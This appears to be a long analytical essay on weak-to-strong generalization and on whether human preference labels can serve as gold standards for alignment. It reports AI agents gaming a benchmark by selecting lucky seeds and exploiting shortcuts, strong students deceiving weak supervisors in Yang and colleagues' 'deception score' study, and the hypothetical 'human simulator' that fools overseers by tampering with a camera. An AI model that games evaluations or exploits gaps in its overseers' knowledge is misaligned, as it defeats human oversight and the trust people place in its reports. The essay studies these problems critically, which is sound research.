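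So the choice of raters affects what a model does after training, even when everyone draws on the same pool. However, each person rated only five replies, so two groups did not necessarily rate the same ones. The comparison also measures how the trained models behave, not whether a model trained on one group's ratings can predict another's. Raters within a group often disagreed too, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 for every group.

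*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether language models can learn to predict how an individual will rate a text. Giving the model the person's gender, age, race and education during fine-tuning did not help significantly, but training on that person's earlier ratings helped a lot. An experiment that swapped labels between groups defined by these four traits might therefore find little loss in performance and still miss large differences between individuals.

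### Choosing methods by their score on one gold set

Researchers also use gold labels to decide which training methods to keep. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they evaluated students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they set aside their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end of the project.

This protects against luck, which can matter a lot when many methods are compared. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good methods on a test of 1,000 items, where each accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 2.8 points above the average by chance. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, that adds 0.28 to its PGR. The real effect would be smaller because the methods are tested on the same items, so their errors tend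 to be correlated.

New test items from the same annotators would show whether a method won by luck, but a method that won because it was good at learning those annotators' tastes would keep winning. Testing on a held-out larger model has the same problem, because the labels still come from the same people. Burns and colleagues had only one mixture of preference data for reward modelling, so they had no second set of human judgments to hold back.

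In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the best method often changed with the gold set. The study compared plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss, SEAM and ANCHOR. The method with the highest in-distribution score was also the best in only 9 or 10 of the 24 tests on other datasets, depending on how one counts a tie. Picking a method at random would have been right six times on average. On Llama and HelpSteer3, the confidence loss left the student 2.1 points below its supervisor, so a researcher who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would have rejected it. Yet the same student scored 61.0% on HH-Helpful, compared with 54.4% for the student trained with plain fine-tuning.

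Automated research makes this selection much more intense. Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training for a total of 800 hours to improve one PGR on chat preferences. The test combined pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data, with pairs from two public tests for reward models, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Because submissions were unlimited, the agents could tune their methods to the whole mixture, so their final PGR of 0.97 is not clear evidence that success on one set of judgments carries over to another. Some agents trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

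The team tested whether the two best methods worked elsewhere by applying them to maths and coding tasks that the agents had not used in their search. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice what the researchers' hand-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. Maths and code have answers that can be checked, so these results don't show that a method that predicts one group's preferences well will also predict another's well.

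The trial on Anthropic's production data came closer to testing whether success carries over, since it used a different set of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was half a point. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of item and, where the supervisor seems unreliable, relies more on the strong model's own preferences from before fine-tuning. On the production comparisons, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for them was too crude, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token. Since the models, data and labels all changed, the trial can't show whether different human judgments affected the result.

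Testing on a second dataset can miss a shortcut if both datasets allow it. In the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used this instead of the supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns like this also did well on the separate problems they had reserved as a harder test. They recommend letting agents search across several domains and datasets, then testing the winning methods on new ones.

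## When the strong model departs from the gold label, which of them is wrong?

When a model picks the reply that a worker rejected, the choice counts as an error in PGR. Some researchers who study these disagreements conclude that the worker made a mistake and that the model's label is better to train on. Others conclude that the model is departing from human values and should not overrule its supervisor.

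The two views call for opposite training methods. The confidence loss replaces part of each weak label with the student's own answer, which helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree and hurts otherwise. To choose between the views, researchers need a *referee*, a person or model that decides which reply was really better. So far the referee has mostly been another reward model or GPT-4.

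### A small model against the crowdworkers

One case against the workers' labels comes from Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, on the workers' labels for half of HH-RLHF and had it label the other half. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make preferred replies more probable and needs no separate reward model. The trained model gives each reply a score:

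score = β × log(probability of the reply after preference training / its probability before)

β is a constant, so a reply scores high if preference training made the model more likely to write it. The higher-scoring reply in each pair becomes the preferred one. Tao and Li then trained larger models on these pairs, once with the small model's labels and once with the workers', and had both versions write replies to new prompts.

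The main evaluator was a reward model based on Mistral-7B. For all seven student models, it gave a higher average score to the version trained on the small model's labels than to the one trained on the workers' labels. The leads were small, for example 6.91 against 6.69 for a 13-billion-parameter OPT student. With the smallest student and five different splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts and preferred each version about half the time. The evidence is therefore stronger that the small model's labels were as good as the workers' than that they were better.

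The small model disagreed with the workers on 39.4% of the pairs. The referee scored the worker's choice higher on 55.7% of these disputed pairs and the model's choice higher on 44.3%. The average score was 5.53 for the workers' choices and 5.17 for the model's. Tao and Li take the 44.3% as a sign that the model can sometimes surpass human judgment. Across the whole half of the dataset, the referee scored the worker's choice higher on about 21.9% of pairs and the model's on about 17.5%. If the referee's scores were the gold labels, the workers would be more accurate than the small model by about 4.5 percentage points.

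Slightly worse labels can still train an equally good student if the errors fall on pairs where the choice hardly matters. Tao and Li trained a student only on the disputed pairs, using labels that contradicted the worker every time. Fine-tuning raised its average score from 2.2 to 4.0. When they reversed the workers' labels on an equally large random sample of pairs, the score fell to 1.5. A random sample includes many pairs with one clearly better reply, and reversing those labels teaches the student to write bad replies.

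The small model also learned the task entirely from the workers. When its answer differs from a worker's, it is applying a pattern from tens of thousands of other choices in the same dataset. Even if its answer is right, this may only show that the pooled judgment of many workers is more accurate than one worker's choice, just as a majority of five annotators is usually more accurate than a single one, and not that the model judges helpfulness better than people do.

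### Training only on the confident labels

Afzali and colleagues report a larger lead. They had OPT-125M label pairs from HH-RLHF, kept the 30% it was most confident about, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student on them. For harmlessness, this student reached a gold reward accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 66.2% for one trained on the workers' labels. A Skywork reward model determined these scores by comparing replies from before and after preference training. The Skywork model was itself trained on preference data that people and AI models had curated together.

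The student scored 67.4% when trained on all of the small model's labels instead of only the confident 30%. Most of the 6.1-point lead therefore came from selecting pairs, a benefit the students trained on human labels did not have. Training on the workers' labels for the same confident pairs would show whether the small model's labels were better or whether it had just picked the easiest pairs.

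The students also start from different points, because each first learned to imitate the preferred replies, and the two sets of labels mark different replies as preferred. A student that starts from a worse point has more room to improve. But in a direct comparison between versions of a larger Qwen student, the one trained on the small model's labels, weighted by confidence, still scored higher on more than half of the prompts in each of four datasets.

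Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores for human labels vary a good deal. For the combined helpful and harmless data, the paper reports scores of 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another for the OPT student trained on human labels, apparently in the same setting. In the second comparison, human labels beat the confidence-weighted method, which scored 69.9%. They also came out ahead in that comparison when the student trained on all of them, with 71.9%.

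Another result in the paper casts doubt on the referee. Afzali and colleagues repeated Tao and Li's method and checked how often the small models agreed with the workers. On the combined data, OPT-125M agreed with them 52.1% of the time and a small Qwen model 52.6%, both close to chance. Yet students trained on the small models' labels scored slightly higher on average than students trained on the workers' labels (61.2% against 59.9% for OPT, and 68.1% against 67.3% for Qwen).

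The workers' labels may be almost worthless as a guide to quality. Or the referee's scores may reflect something that preference training produces with either set of labels, such as a more fluent style. Tao and Li's experiment with reversed labels counts against a simple version of that idea, since bad enough labels did lower the score. Whatever the explanation, the referee's scores are poor evidence that the workers were wrong if they barely differ between the workers' labels and labels that look almost random by the workers' standard.

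### A strong model that prefers the helpful answer

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of disagreements in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The paper introduced SEAM, which later served as a baseline in the transfer tests. To explain the danger, they imagine a user who asks an AI for its opinion on current immigration policies. In one reply, the AI says it has no personal opinions and offers information instead. In the other, it calls the policies unfair to people seeking better opportunities.

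Li, Miao and colleagues consider the first reply correct because they think an AI shouldn't give personal opinions on sensitive topics. A strong model with broad knowledge but no training in this norm might confidently choose the second reply as more helpful. If researchers let the strong model correct the supervisor's labels, it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The paper calls this a *risky correction* and warns that humans would no longer control alignment.

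SEAM therefore leaves the final label to the weak model, but the strong model still has a lot of influence because the weak model reads its written reasons before deciding. The strong model bases these reasons on principles it chooses from a list of 11, such as "Objective", "Engaging" and "Privacy Protection", and the method keeps adding principles as long as they increase the strong model's confidence in its own preference.

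The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had alignment training, and Qwen2-7B, a larger model that had only been pretrained. They treated the gold labels as correct. The table shows how often different labelling methods agreed with those labels on two harmlessness datasets, CAI-Harmless and the harmless half of HH-RLHF.

| Method of labelling | Agreement with HH-RLHF workers | Agreement with CAI-Harmless labels |
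|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Weak model, most confident half only | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Strong model alone | 45.2% | 55.8% |
| Weak model, corrected where the strong model is confident | 44.1% | 54.1% |
| Only pairs on which both models agree | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| SEAM, all pairs | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| SEAM, half of the pairs | 57.8% | 68.2% |

Li, Miao and colleagues blame the correction methods' low scores on the strong model's lack of human values, but the supposedly aligned weak model agreed with the workers even less often. Corrections by the strong model slightly raised agreement with the workers on both datasets, while discarding pairs on which the two models disagreed lowered it by about two points on HH-RLHF. It is plausible that correction is risky, but these results are only weak evidence for it.

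The weak model's 42.6% agreement with the workers' labels is stranger than the effect of the corrections, because random guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell further when the researchers kept only the labels about which the model was most confident, so it was evidently following some pattern that runs against the workers' choices. It may have been choosing the more helpful or informative reply, as alignment training encourages, while the workers' labels mark the less harmful one. If so, the model and the workers used different criteria, and their disagreement doesn't show that either applied their own criterion wrongly.

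SEAM's success on the HH-RLHF harmlessness labels also looks less impressive judged by accuracy. After training on SEAM's labels, the strong student agreed with the workers on 50.2% of the test pairs, about the same as random guessing. The weak model had scored 44.5% and the ceiling 64.1%, which gives a PGR of 29%.

Evaluation by GPT-4 gave a different result from the gold labels. The researchers had several trained models judge preference pairs and fine-tuned a language model on each judge's choices. GPT-4 then compared the language model's replies from before and after this training. The new replies won 73.5% of the comparisons and lost 15.6% when SEAM's student was the judge, and won 72.7% and lost 19.2% when the ceiling was. The student contradicted the workers' harmlessness labels far more often than the ceiling did, yet GPT-4 rated the resulting replies at least as highly, so by GPT-4's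 preferences the departures did no harm.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and "deception"

Yang and colleagues trained one student on a weak model's harmlessness labels alone and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal. In some cases, the first student's answer matched the harmlessness gold label but the second student's did not. They call these losses the *conflict tax*.

They worry most about losses that the supervisor couldn't notice. Their *deception score* is the share of the conflict tax that falls on items the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't:

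deception score = matching answers lost on items only the strong model knows / all matching answers lost

The gold labels enter this measure twice, since they decide both which items a model knows and which answers count as lost.

Yang and colleagues created the conflict either explicitly, by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for favouring the harmful reply, or implicitly, by adding the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the deception scores were all around 0.2 or higher and sometimes exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors.

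That pattern could appear even if the student has no tendency to exploit the supervisor's ignorance. Suppose a student trained on harmlessness alone gives 2,800 answers that match the gold labels, 1,120 (40%) of them on items that only the strong model can label correctly. If the helpfulness labels then make it change 200 of these answers at random, about 80 of the changes will fall on those items, for a deception score of 0.4. A more capable student can correctly label more items that its supervisor can't, so the score rises even though the changes remain random. Yang and colleagues mention this as one of two possible reasons for the trend, the other being that stronger students have a greater tendency to deceive.

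They suggest that a student might use the probabilities in the weak labels to detect gaps in its supervisor's knowledge. But the effect also appeared in preference training, where the labels show only which reply the supervisor chose. Adding an intermediate model between supervisor and student reduced the effect somewhat.

In the explicit version, the gold labels matter less for deciding what went wrong. Some individual labels may still have been wrong, but the student began to make more harmful predictions overall because the researchers rewarded such predictions.

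The implicit version is harder to interpret because both sets of labels are meant to record something people want. If a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take, the harmlessness labels might favour a referral to a doctor, while the helpfulness labels might favour a direct answer with the dose. A student that switches to the direct answer departs from one gold standard and moves closer to another. This switch counts as a loss because Yang and colleagues made harmlessness the target, but the opposite switch could count as a loss if the target were helpfulness.

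A student can make such a switch even when it has learned both goals correctly. It may rate the direct answer as both riskier and more useful, and give more weight to usefulness. Neither set of labels specifies how much extra help would justify how much extra risk.

### How far can the referee be trusted?

Tao and Li use a reward model because gold scores from human annotators are expensive, and they describe GPT-4 as a proxy for human evaluation, so both are substitutes for human judges. They say the reward model was trained on Unified-Feedback, but not whose judgments that dataset contains. If those judges preferred direct answers and Anthropic's workers preferred clarifying questions, the workers' labels would look like errors. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks which vegetables are healthiest. The small model chose a reply that lists kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage,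 which the reward model scored 6.82. The worker chose a reply that asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients, which the reward model scored 3.25.

Tao and Li found a similar result with two other reward models, so it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the first. But reward models trained on similar preferences can share a bias, such as favoring longer or more confident replies. Their agreement would then add little evidence that the workers were wrong.

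An unbiased referee may still be too unreliable to help. Suppose every disputed pair has one truly better reply, and the referee is equally reliable whether the worker or the model is right. Let h be the share of disputed pairs on which the worker is right, and r the share on which the referee is right. The referee then favours the model at this rate:

share favouring the model = r × (1 − h) + (1 − r) × h

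Tao and Li's figure is 0.443, but it fits very different values of h, depending on the referee.

| Referee is right on | Worker is right on |
|---|---|
| 100% of disputed pairs | 56% |
| 75% | 61% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 56% | 100% |

The finding that the model's choice was better "nearly half" the time could therefore mean that the workers were wrong on 44% of the disputed pairs, or that the workers were never wrong and the referee was mostly guessing.

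GPT-4, at least, seems to have been close to guessing on the disputed pairs. Tao and Li asked it ten times to choose between the replies in each of 100 such pairs. On average, it gave its more frequent answer 66% of the time, compared with about 62% expected from ten coin tosses and 84% on pairs where the small model and the worker agreed. Even if the answer GPT-4 would give more often in the long run were always correct, a single answer on a disputed pair would be right only about 62% of the time.

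In Tao and Li's comparison, GPT-4 picked the small model's choice on 46% of disputed pairs. If r is 0.62, the workers were right on two thirds of those pairs. But if the 46% were five points higher, the workers would be right on only 46% of them, and if it were five points lower, on 88%. GPT-4's verdicts are therefore very weak evidence of who was right on these pairs.

### What could settle a disagreement?

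Some disputed replies contain factual claims, which are better checked in a reference book than with a reward model. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a beginner asks why anyone would wear a life jacket while snorkelling. The small model chose a reply that says a life jacket isn't supposed to prevent you from going underwater. The worker chose one that says beginners may feel more comfortable wearing one. GPT-4 favoured each reply in five of its ten answers. Life jackets are meant to keep people at the surface, so the worker's choice was probably better on the facts, although snorkelling vests that can be deflated for a dive come closer to the small model's description.

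Checking the facts doesn't always show which choice was right, though. Another user asked why body weight affects alcohol tolerance. The worker chose a reply that says the body stores alcohol as fat, which is false. The small model chose a more cautious reply, which says that heavier people may have a lower tolerance. That is also misleading, because a larger body usually contains more water to dilute the same drink. The referee gave the cautious reply 8.05 and the other 6.66. A fact-checker would reject the worker's reply but wouldn't endorse the model's, so anyone who had to choose between them would have to decide whether a hedged error is better than one stated outright.

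Researchers could also give the worker the relevant facts and ask them to choose again. Somebody who chose the reply about stored alcohol might change their mind on learning that it is false, and the original label would then be wrong by the worker's own standard, which the researchers don't have to share. This test works best if workers aren't told which reply they chose before or which one the model prefers. If a worker changes their answer without any new information, it may only be because they never had a firm preference.

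Arguments from a strong model are poorer evidence than facts because they can persuade a judge of the wrong answer. Li, Miao and colleagues also tested a debate, in which two copies of the strong model argued before the weak one chose a label. On the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs, the weak model's agreement with the workers fell from 60.2% to 55.5%. People may resist bad arguments better than a small language model does, but someone who reverses a label after reading a model's argument may still have been talked out of a correct one.

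The worker's reasons would also help, but HH-RLHF doesn't record them. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, a user wants to tie balloons to a neighbour's dog so that it floats into the sky. The worker preferred the reply "I'm not very good at balloon launchers." The small model preferred a reply telling the user to get proper training and experience first, with a confidence weight of 0.91 out of 1. If the worker thought the advice about training made the plan sound acceptable, the label reflects a sensible judgment about harm, and confidence weighting strengthens the opposite judgment. If the worker found the balloon joke funny, the label is weak evidence about harm. Workers asked later might make up a reason, so it would be more useful to collect reasons along with the original choices.

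For some pairs, neither label is correct, and more information wouldn't change that. In another of the paper's examples, both replies read "You're welcome." The worker and the small model picked different ones, and accuracy would count the disagreement as an error.

The immigration example is harder because the replies do differ and the choice matters to people. A fact-checker could test a claim about what the policies do, but not whether an AI should share an opinion about them. The rule that it shouldn't comes from a list that Li, Miao and colleagues compiled from academic work and AI companies' guidelines. Two workers might know the facts, hear the arguments and still disagree about whether the AI should give its opinion. No evidence about immigration would then show that either of them labelled the pair wrongly.

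## Does recovering human judgments show alignment with human values?

Even if a student agreed with every gold label, that would not show what it had learned. In an invented harmlessness item, a man writes that his mother refuses to take her blood pressure tablets, and asks how to give them to her without her noticing. Reply A tells him to crush the tablets and stir them into jam. Reply B declines to help him trick her and suggests asking her doctor to find out why she refuses. The crowdworker thinks leaving her blood pressure untreated is the greater danger and marks reply B as more harmful, so the gold label prefers reply A.

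A student that matches the workers on thousands of such items can evidently predict their choices. Accuracy and PGR measure only how well it does this. Researchers need a further premise for each stronger conclusion: that the student knows what the workers would say if they were better informed, that it grasps what people value or what is right, or that it will act on those values when it writes its own replies or handles a pharmacy's orders.

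### The human simulator

The worry about models that merely predict people began with questions of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A clever enough sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what the camera will show after such tampering, the AI must in some sense know about it. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

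People can label the reporter's training examples only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* translates the AI's own picture of what is happening into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between what the person *should* believe and what the person *would* believe. The two reporters give the same answers until the AI does something that fools people. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

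Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who had secretly tampered with the camera could label that scene correctly, and the label would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. A reporter that imitates the best-informed human possible would give the same label, but it would still miss any trick that no human understands.

The tablets raise such a factual question, because some blood pressure tablets release their drug slowly over the day, and crushing one releases the whole dose at once. If a test asked whether the jam method is medically safe, a simulator of uninformed workers would be marked wrong if a pharmacist wrote the answer key, but right if the key were the workers' own choice. Suppose 1,000 harmlessness items each depend on a medical fact, and the workers get 100 of them wrong.

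| Student | Scored by the facts | Scored by the workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes by the facts | 100% | 90% |
| Perfectly simulates the workers | 90% | 100% |

If the weak supervisor matches 70% of the workers' labels and the strong ceiling matches 90%, the student that goes by the facts has a PGR of 1 because it also matches 90%, and the simulator has a PGR of 1.5 because it matches 100%. No real student would reach 100%, because it couldn't predict workers' random mistakes. But a student can learn the false beliefs about medicine that many workers share.

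Using human judgments as ground truth undermines the analogy behind the experiments. The weak supervisor is supposed to represent humans, and a good student doesn't copy its mistakes. But in experiments on preferences, human judgments also determine the correct answers, so a model that simulates humans gets a perfect score. Burns and colleagues worry about this same behavior as a failure in future systems.

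It is unclear what the alternative to simulation would be for the value-laden part of the item. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to straightforward questions about the world, and they count a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A model would fail in this sense if it answered that crushing the tablets was safe while predicting what the sudden dose would do. But the question of whether it harms a competent adult to trick her for the sake of her health may have no unambiguous answer, and a direct translator can report a fact about harm only if there is one for the model to know.

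### When the supervisor's answer is easy to copy

When Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to every prompt, the student models recovered almost none of the performance gap on average, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

Copying ruined these scores only because the supervisor's verdicts differed from the gold labels. If the prompts had contained the gold labels instead, copying them would have produced perfect scores.

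Human answers may be almost as easy for future models to copy as those written-in verdicts. Burns and colleagues call this difference from today's student models *imitation saliency*. A method that keeps a student from copying a small model may therefore fail to keep it from copying people.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls a second difference between its experiments and the future problem *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining text already contains examples of people doing many of the test tasks well. Questions similar to those in SciQ, for example, very probably appear there in some form. It may be easier to use weak labels to bring out an ability that the model has already seen in text than superhuman knowledge that no text contains.

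In experiments on harm and ethics, a model's exposure to people's opinions in pretraining makes its agreement with human judgments harder to interpret. For example, people constantly argue online about how to treat ageing parents, and a large model has probably absorbed more of what they say about hiding medicine in a parent's food than a small one has. If the large student then beats its small supervisor, it may have a better grasp of harm, or it may just have memorised more of people's opinions about harm. Either would raise its score, because the gold labels are also people's opinions.

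Burns and colleagues removed pretraining leakage in one experiment, which used photographs. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and their students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So weak supervision can bring out knowledge that nobody spelled out in the pretraining data. The same experiment seems hard to run on ethics, because a language model that had never read a moral opinion would be difficult to produce and might not understand the questions.

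Learning from opinions has some merit, however. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words by learning how people use them. Children presumably learn what "cruel" means in a similar way. But someone who has mastered the word can also say that most people are wrong about a particular case, and a student model that did so in these experiments would score lower.

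### Would better-informed workers say the same?

A model can try to serve people in several ways that are easy to confuse. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. The son's instruction is to hide the tablets, and his intention is presumably to keep his mother well. His behaviour suggests that he prefers deceiving her to arguing with her, but he might not if he knew about slow-release tablets. None of this tells us what would be good for his mother or what a model ought to do.

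The gold label records which reply a stranger judged more harmful, not any of the son's preferences. Treating a high score as evidence of *informed* judgment assumes that the student corrects for what this stranger didn't know. The score can't confirm that, because each such correction counts as an error. If better information would change 10% of the workers' labels, a student that always gave the informed answer could score at most 90%, so one that scored 95% must sometimes give the uninformed answer. Scores on HH-RLHF are nearer 70%, which is compatible with either kind of student.

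It is also unclear how much information to add. A worker who learns about slow-release tablets will probably switch to reply B, and it seems right to call the first choice a mistake. Gabriel points out that identifying informed preferences requires applying a corrective filter to people's actual choices, so the result no longer rests on observation alone. The filter might add only the medical facts, or also an account of how it feels to discover that your son has been drugging your food.

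People sometimes change their minds without learning anything new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning about the world from what they call genuine value change, for example when people adapt to their circumstances or take up a new way of life. Someone who has spent three years caring for a stubborn parent may judge the jam reply more leniently than before. She may have learned something about what such parents need, or she may have become used to overruling one. In the second case, her new judgment is no better informed than her old one, and there is no single answer that she "would give if informed".

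### From judgments to values

Now suppose a pharmacist confirms that these tablets are safe to crush. Workers who know all the relevant facts may still disagree about whether tricking the mother harms her. If a student model predicts their informed answers, we can conclude that it has learned what is right only if we assume that informed judgments are a reliable guide.

Gabriel doubts that information is enough, citing David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or others. More generally, what people do or believe can't by itself establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. He concludes that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices.

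People's judgments can also reflect the treatment they are used to. Gabriel takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to going without. A woman whose children have overruled her for years may say that she doesn't mind, but that is poor evidence that she has lost nothing. Combining many people's judgments doesn't remove such problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most annotators don't notice a certain form of discrimination, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

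Even if every judgment is sound, the labels don't record the reasons behind it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Two well-informed workers may both reject the jam reply, one because the sudden dose is dangerous and the other because the mother has a right to decide what she swallows. In a new item where the pharmacist says the tablets are safe to crush, the first worker may switch to the jam reply, but the second won't. If so, a student that agreed with both workers on the original item can agree with only one on the new item, and its earlier score doesn't show which.

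A worker may also be unable to rank the replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a *preferential gap*, in which someone prefers neither option but doesn't consider them equally good either. Protecting the mother's health and respecting her wishes may be good in such different ways that the worker can't weigh one against the other. HH-RLHF has no label for this. If the worker picks a reply anyway and indicates a clear preference, the student is scored as correct only if it picks the same reply.

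Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also offer a reading of such labels that is more favorable to the experiments. They argue that annotators usually judge whether a reply is good *of its kind*, for instance whether it meets the standard of harmlessness expected of an assistant, rather than report private preferences. Annotators can misapply a standard, so on this reading a label is evidence of something beyond the annotator's opinion. A student model trained on many such judgments might learn the standard itself and apply it better than any one annotator.

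Recovering human judgments works best when the annotators share a standard. Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmless" undefined, so each worker on HH-RLHF largely supplied their own. A student model can still learn what those standards had in common, but that norm would come from a few dozen people's habits, and nobody proposed it and defended it to the people it affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its standards, and data collection for a reward model includes no such process.

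### From judging to acting

A reward model that scores reply B higher has compared two finished replies. An AI system trained with this reward model may still help the son, or behave badly where there are no replies to compare. For example, an AI that manages orders for a pharmacy might notice that a customer has bought slow-release tablets and a pill crusher. It would need to decide whether to say something, and to whom.

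Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to be reasonably good guides in the context where people gave their judgments but unreliable outside it. They also warn that a system trying to collect as much reward as possible across many contexts has an incentive to bring about the contexts where reward is easy to get. In the example, it might steer the son towards a simpler question, which would earn a good score for harmlessness but leave his mother's problem unsolved.

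In the original context, training tests the reward model in ways that an accuracy test doesn't. Reinforcement learning searches for the replies that score highest, including ones unlike any the workers saw. It might find a reply that expresses concern, recommends a doctor and then explains how to crush the tablets. A reward model can rank ordinary pairs well and still overrate that reply. Among their questions for future work, Burns and colleagues ask whether a student that reaches a high PGR on preference data would also have a reward model that can withstand reinforcement learning.

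They see two ways to use whatever weak supervision brings out. In the ideal case, it is robust enough to serve as a reward model. At the other extreme, people could consult the model as an "oracle" without training another system on its scores. This avoids optimisation pressure, but people still have to act on the answers.

Acting also involves weighing harmlessness against other goals. When Yang and colleagues trained student models on two conflicting goals, the models often got harmlessness answers wrong that they had got right when harmlessness was the only goal. A high score for recognising harm does not show how much weight a system will give to it.

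### Does anyone need to solve human values?

Burns and colleagues don't claim that their method would settle moral questions. They want to align the first model that can do alignment research on its own, then have it work on aligning more capable systems. One assumption they list for this plan is "No need to solve human values", meaning that people can put off hard philosophical questions about values, and about how to combine different people's values, until such a model is aligned well enough to avoid egregiously catastrophic outcomes. They say their assumptions may not be valid and that researchers need to test them.

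This is a reasonable limit on the problem. An AI researcher needs to report its results honestly and not endanger people's lives or plant security holes in code, but it doesn't need a view on tablets in jam. Most people would condemn such failures, and whether one has occurred is often a question of fact. Gabriel similarly distinguishes a *minimalist* aim, tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a *maximalist* aim, aligning it with the best or correct set.

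Scores on human preferences matter less for the minimalist aim, though. A student's score on pairs of chat replies, whether it recovers the entire gap or does badly, doesn't establish whether it can find a security hole. Experiments on code and other checkable tasks bear more directly on this plan. The plan also only postpones the question of values, because when the more capable systems begin to act for people who want different things, somebody will have to decide whom they should serve and how.

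A second assumption in the list is that the concepts people care about will be natural to future models. Burns and colleagues hope that a model will have a concept such as honesty and will apply it to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. If so, weak labels only have to identify the concept, and mistakes in them matter little. For harmlessness, a student that had learned from workers who liked the jam reply could still recognise the danger of a crushed slow-release tablet.

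Weak labels might point a student to the concept of "what people would call harmful if they understood everything", and the students' ability to outdo their supervisors lends this idea some support. But the labels might equally point to "what people call harmful", which is surely also a natural concept for a model that has read so much human writing. The two concepts pick out nearly the same replies and differ only where people are mistaken. When the gold labels are human choices, they contain those same mistakes, so the score can't show that the student found the first concept rather than the second.

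One can also defend the experiments without any claim about values. PGR measures how well a method brings out what a strong model can do when the labels are poor. Any target works for this if the strong model learns it better than the weak one. The tastes of 20 crowdworkers are a suitable target, and perhaps a demanding one, since no simple rule describes them. If a method can teach a strong model those tastes from a small model's flawed labels, it might teach a better target equally well once somebody specifies one.

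This seems right as an account of what PGR measures, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect success on other targets, because the methods have worked unevenly. The confidence loss did not help on ChatGPT's preference data. Bootstrapping, which had helped in chess, brought Burns and colleagues only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling in preliminary experiments. Human opinion is also an unusual target because pretraining text is full of it. A better target would still need a supervisor whose labels carry some information about it, and the labels from a small model trained on the workers' choices are a noisy guide to those choices.

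### Shared judgments about severe harm

All of this would matter less if people everywhere agreed about the worst harms, because labels from any population would then be enough. Gabriel sees hope for such agreement in the doctrine of human rights. Several theorists hold that most people, whatever their society, accept that individuals deserve some protection from physical violence and interference with their bodies. Thinkers have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to justify human rights. People can agree on the protection for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*.

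This is persuasive for blatant cases. If the son had asked how to poison his mother, a student that agreed with the workers about the reply would almost certainly agree with most of humanity. There is less evidence from ratings than one might expect, since studies of disagreement have mostly looked at borderline prompts, but it doesn't contradict this. An average over a whole test set is still the wrong measure, because a student could earn a high PGR on thousands of mildly objectionable replies and fail on the few dangerous ones.

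People can also agree on a principle and still disagree on labels. Secretly medicating someone interferes with her body, so the principle seems to rule out the jam reply. The son could answer that he is protecting her from a stroke, and that she also has a right to health care. Gabriel notes that rights not to suffer harm have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including the avoidance of harm, but differed substantially on what the principles mean and how to apply them.

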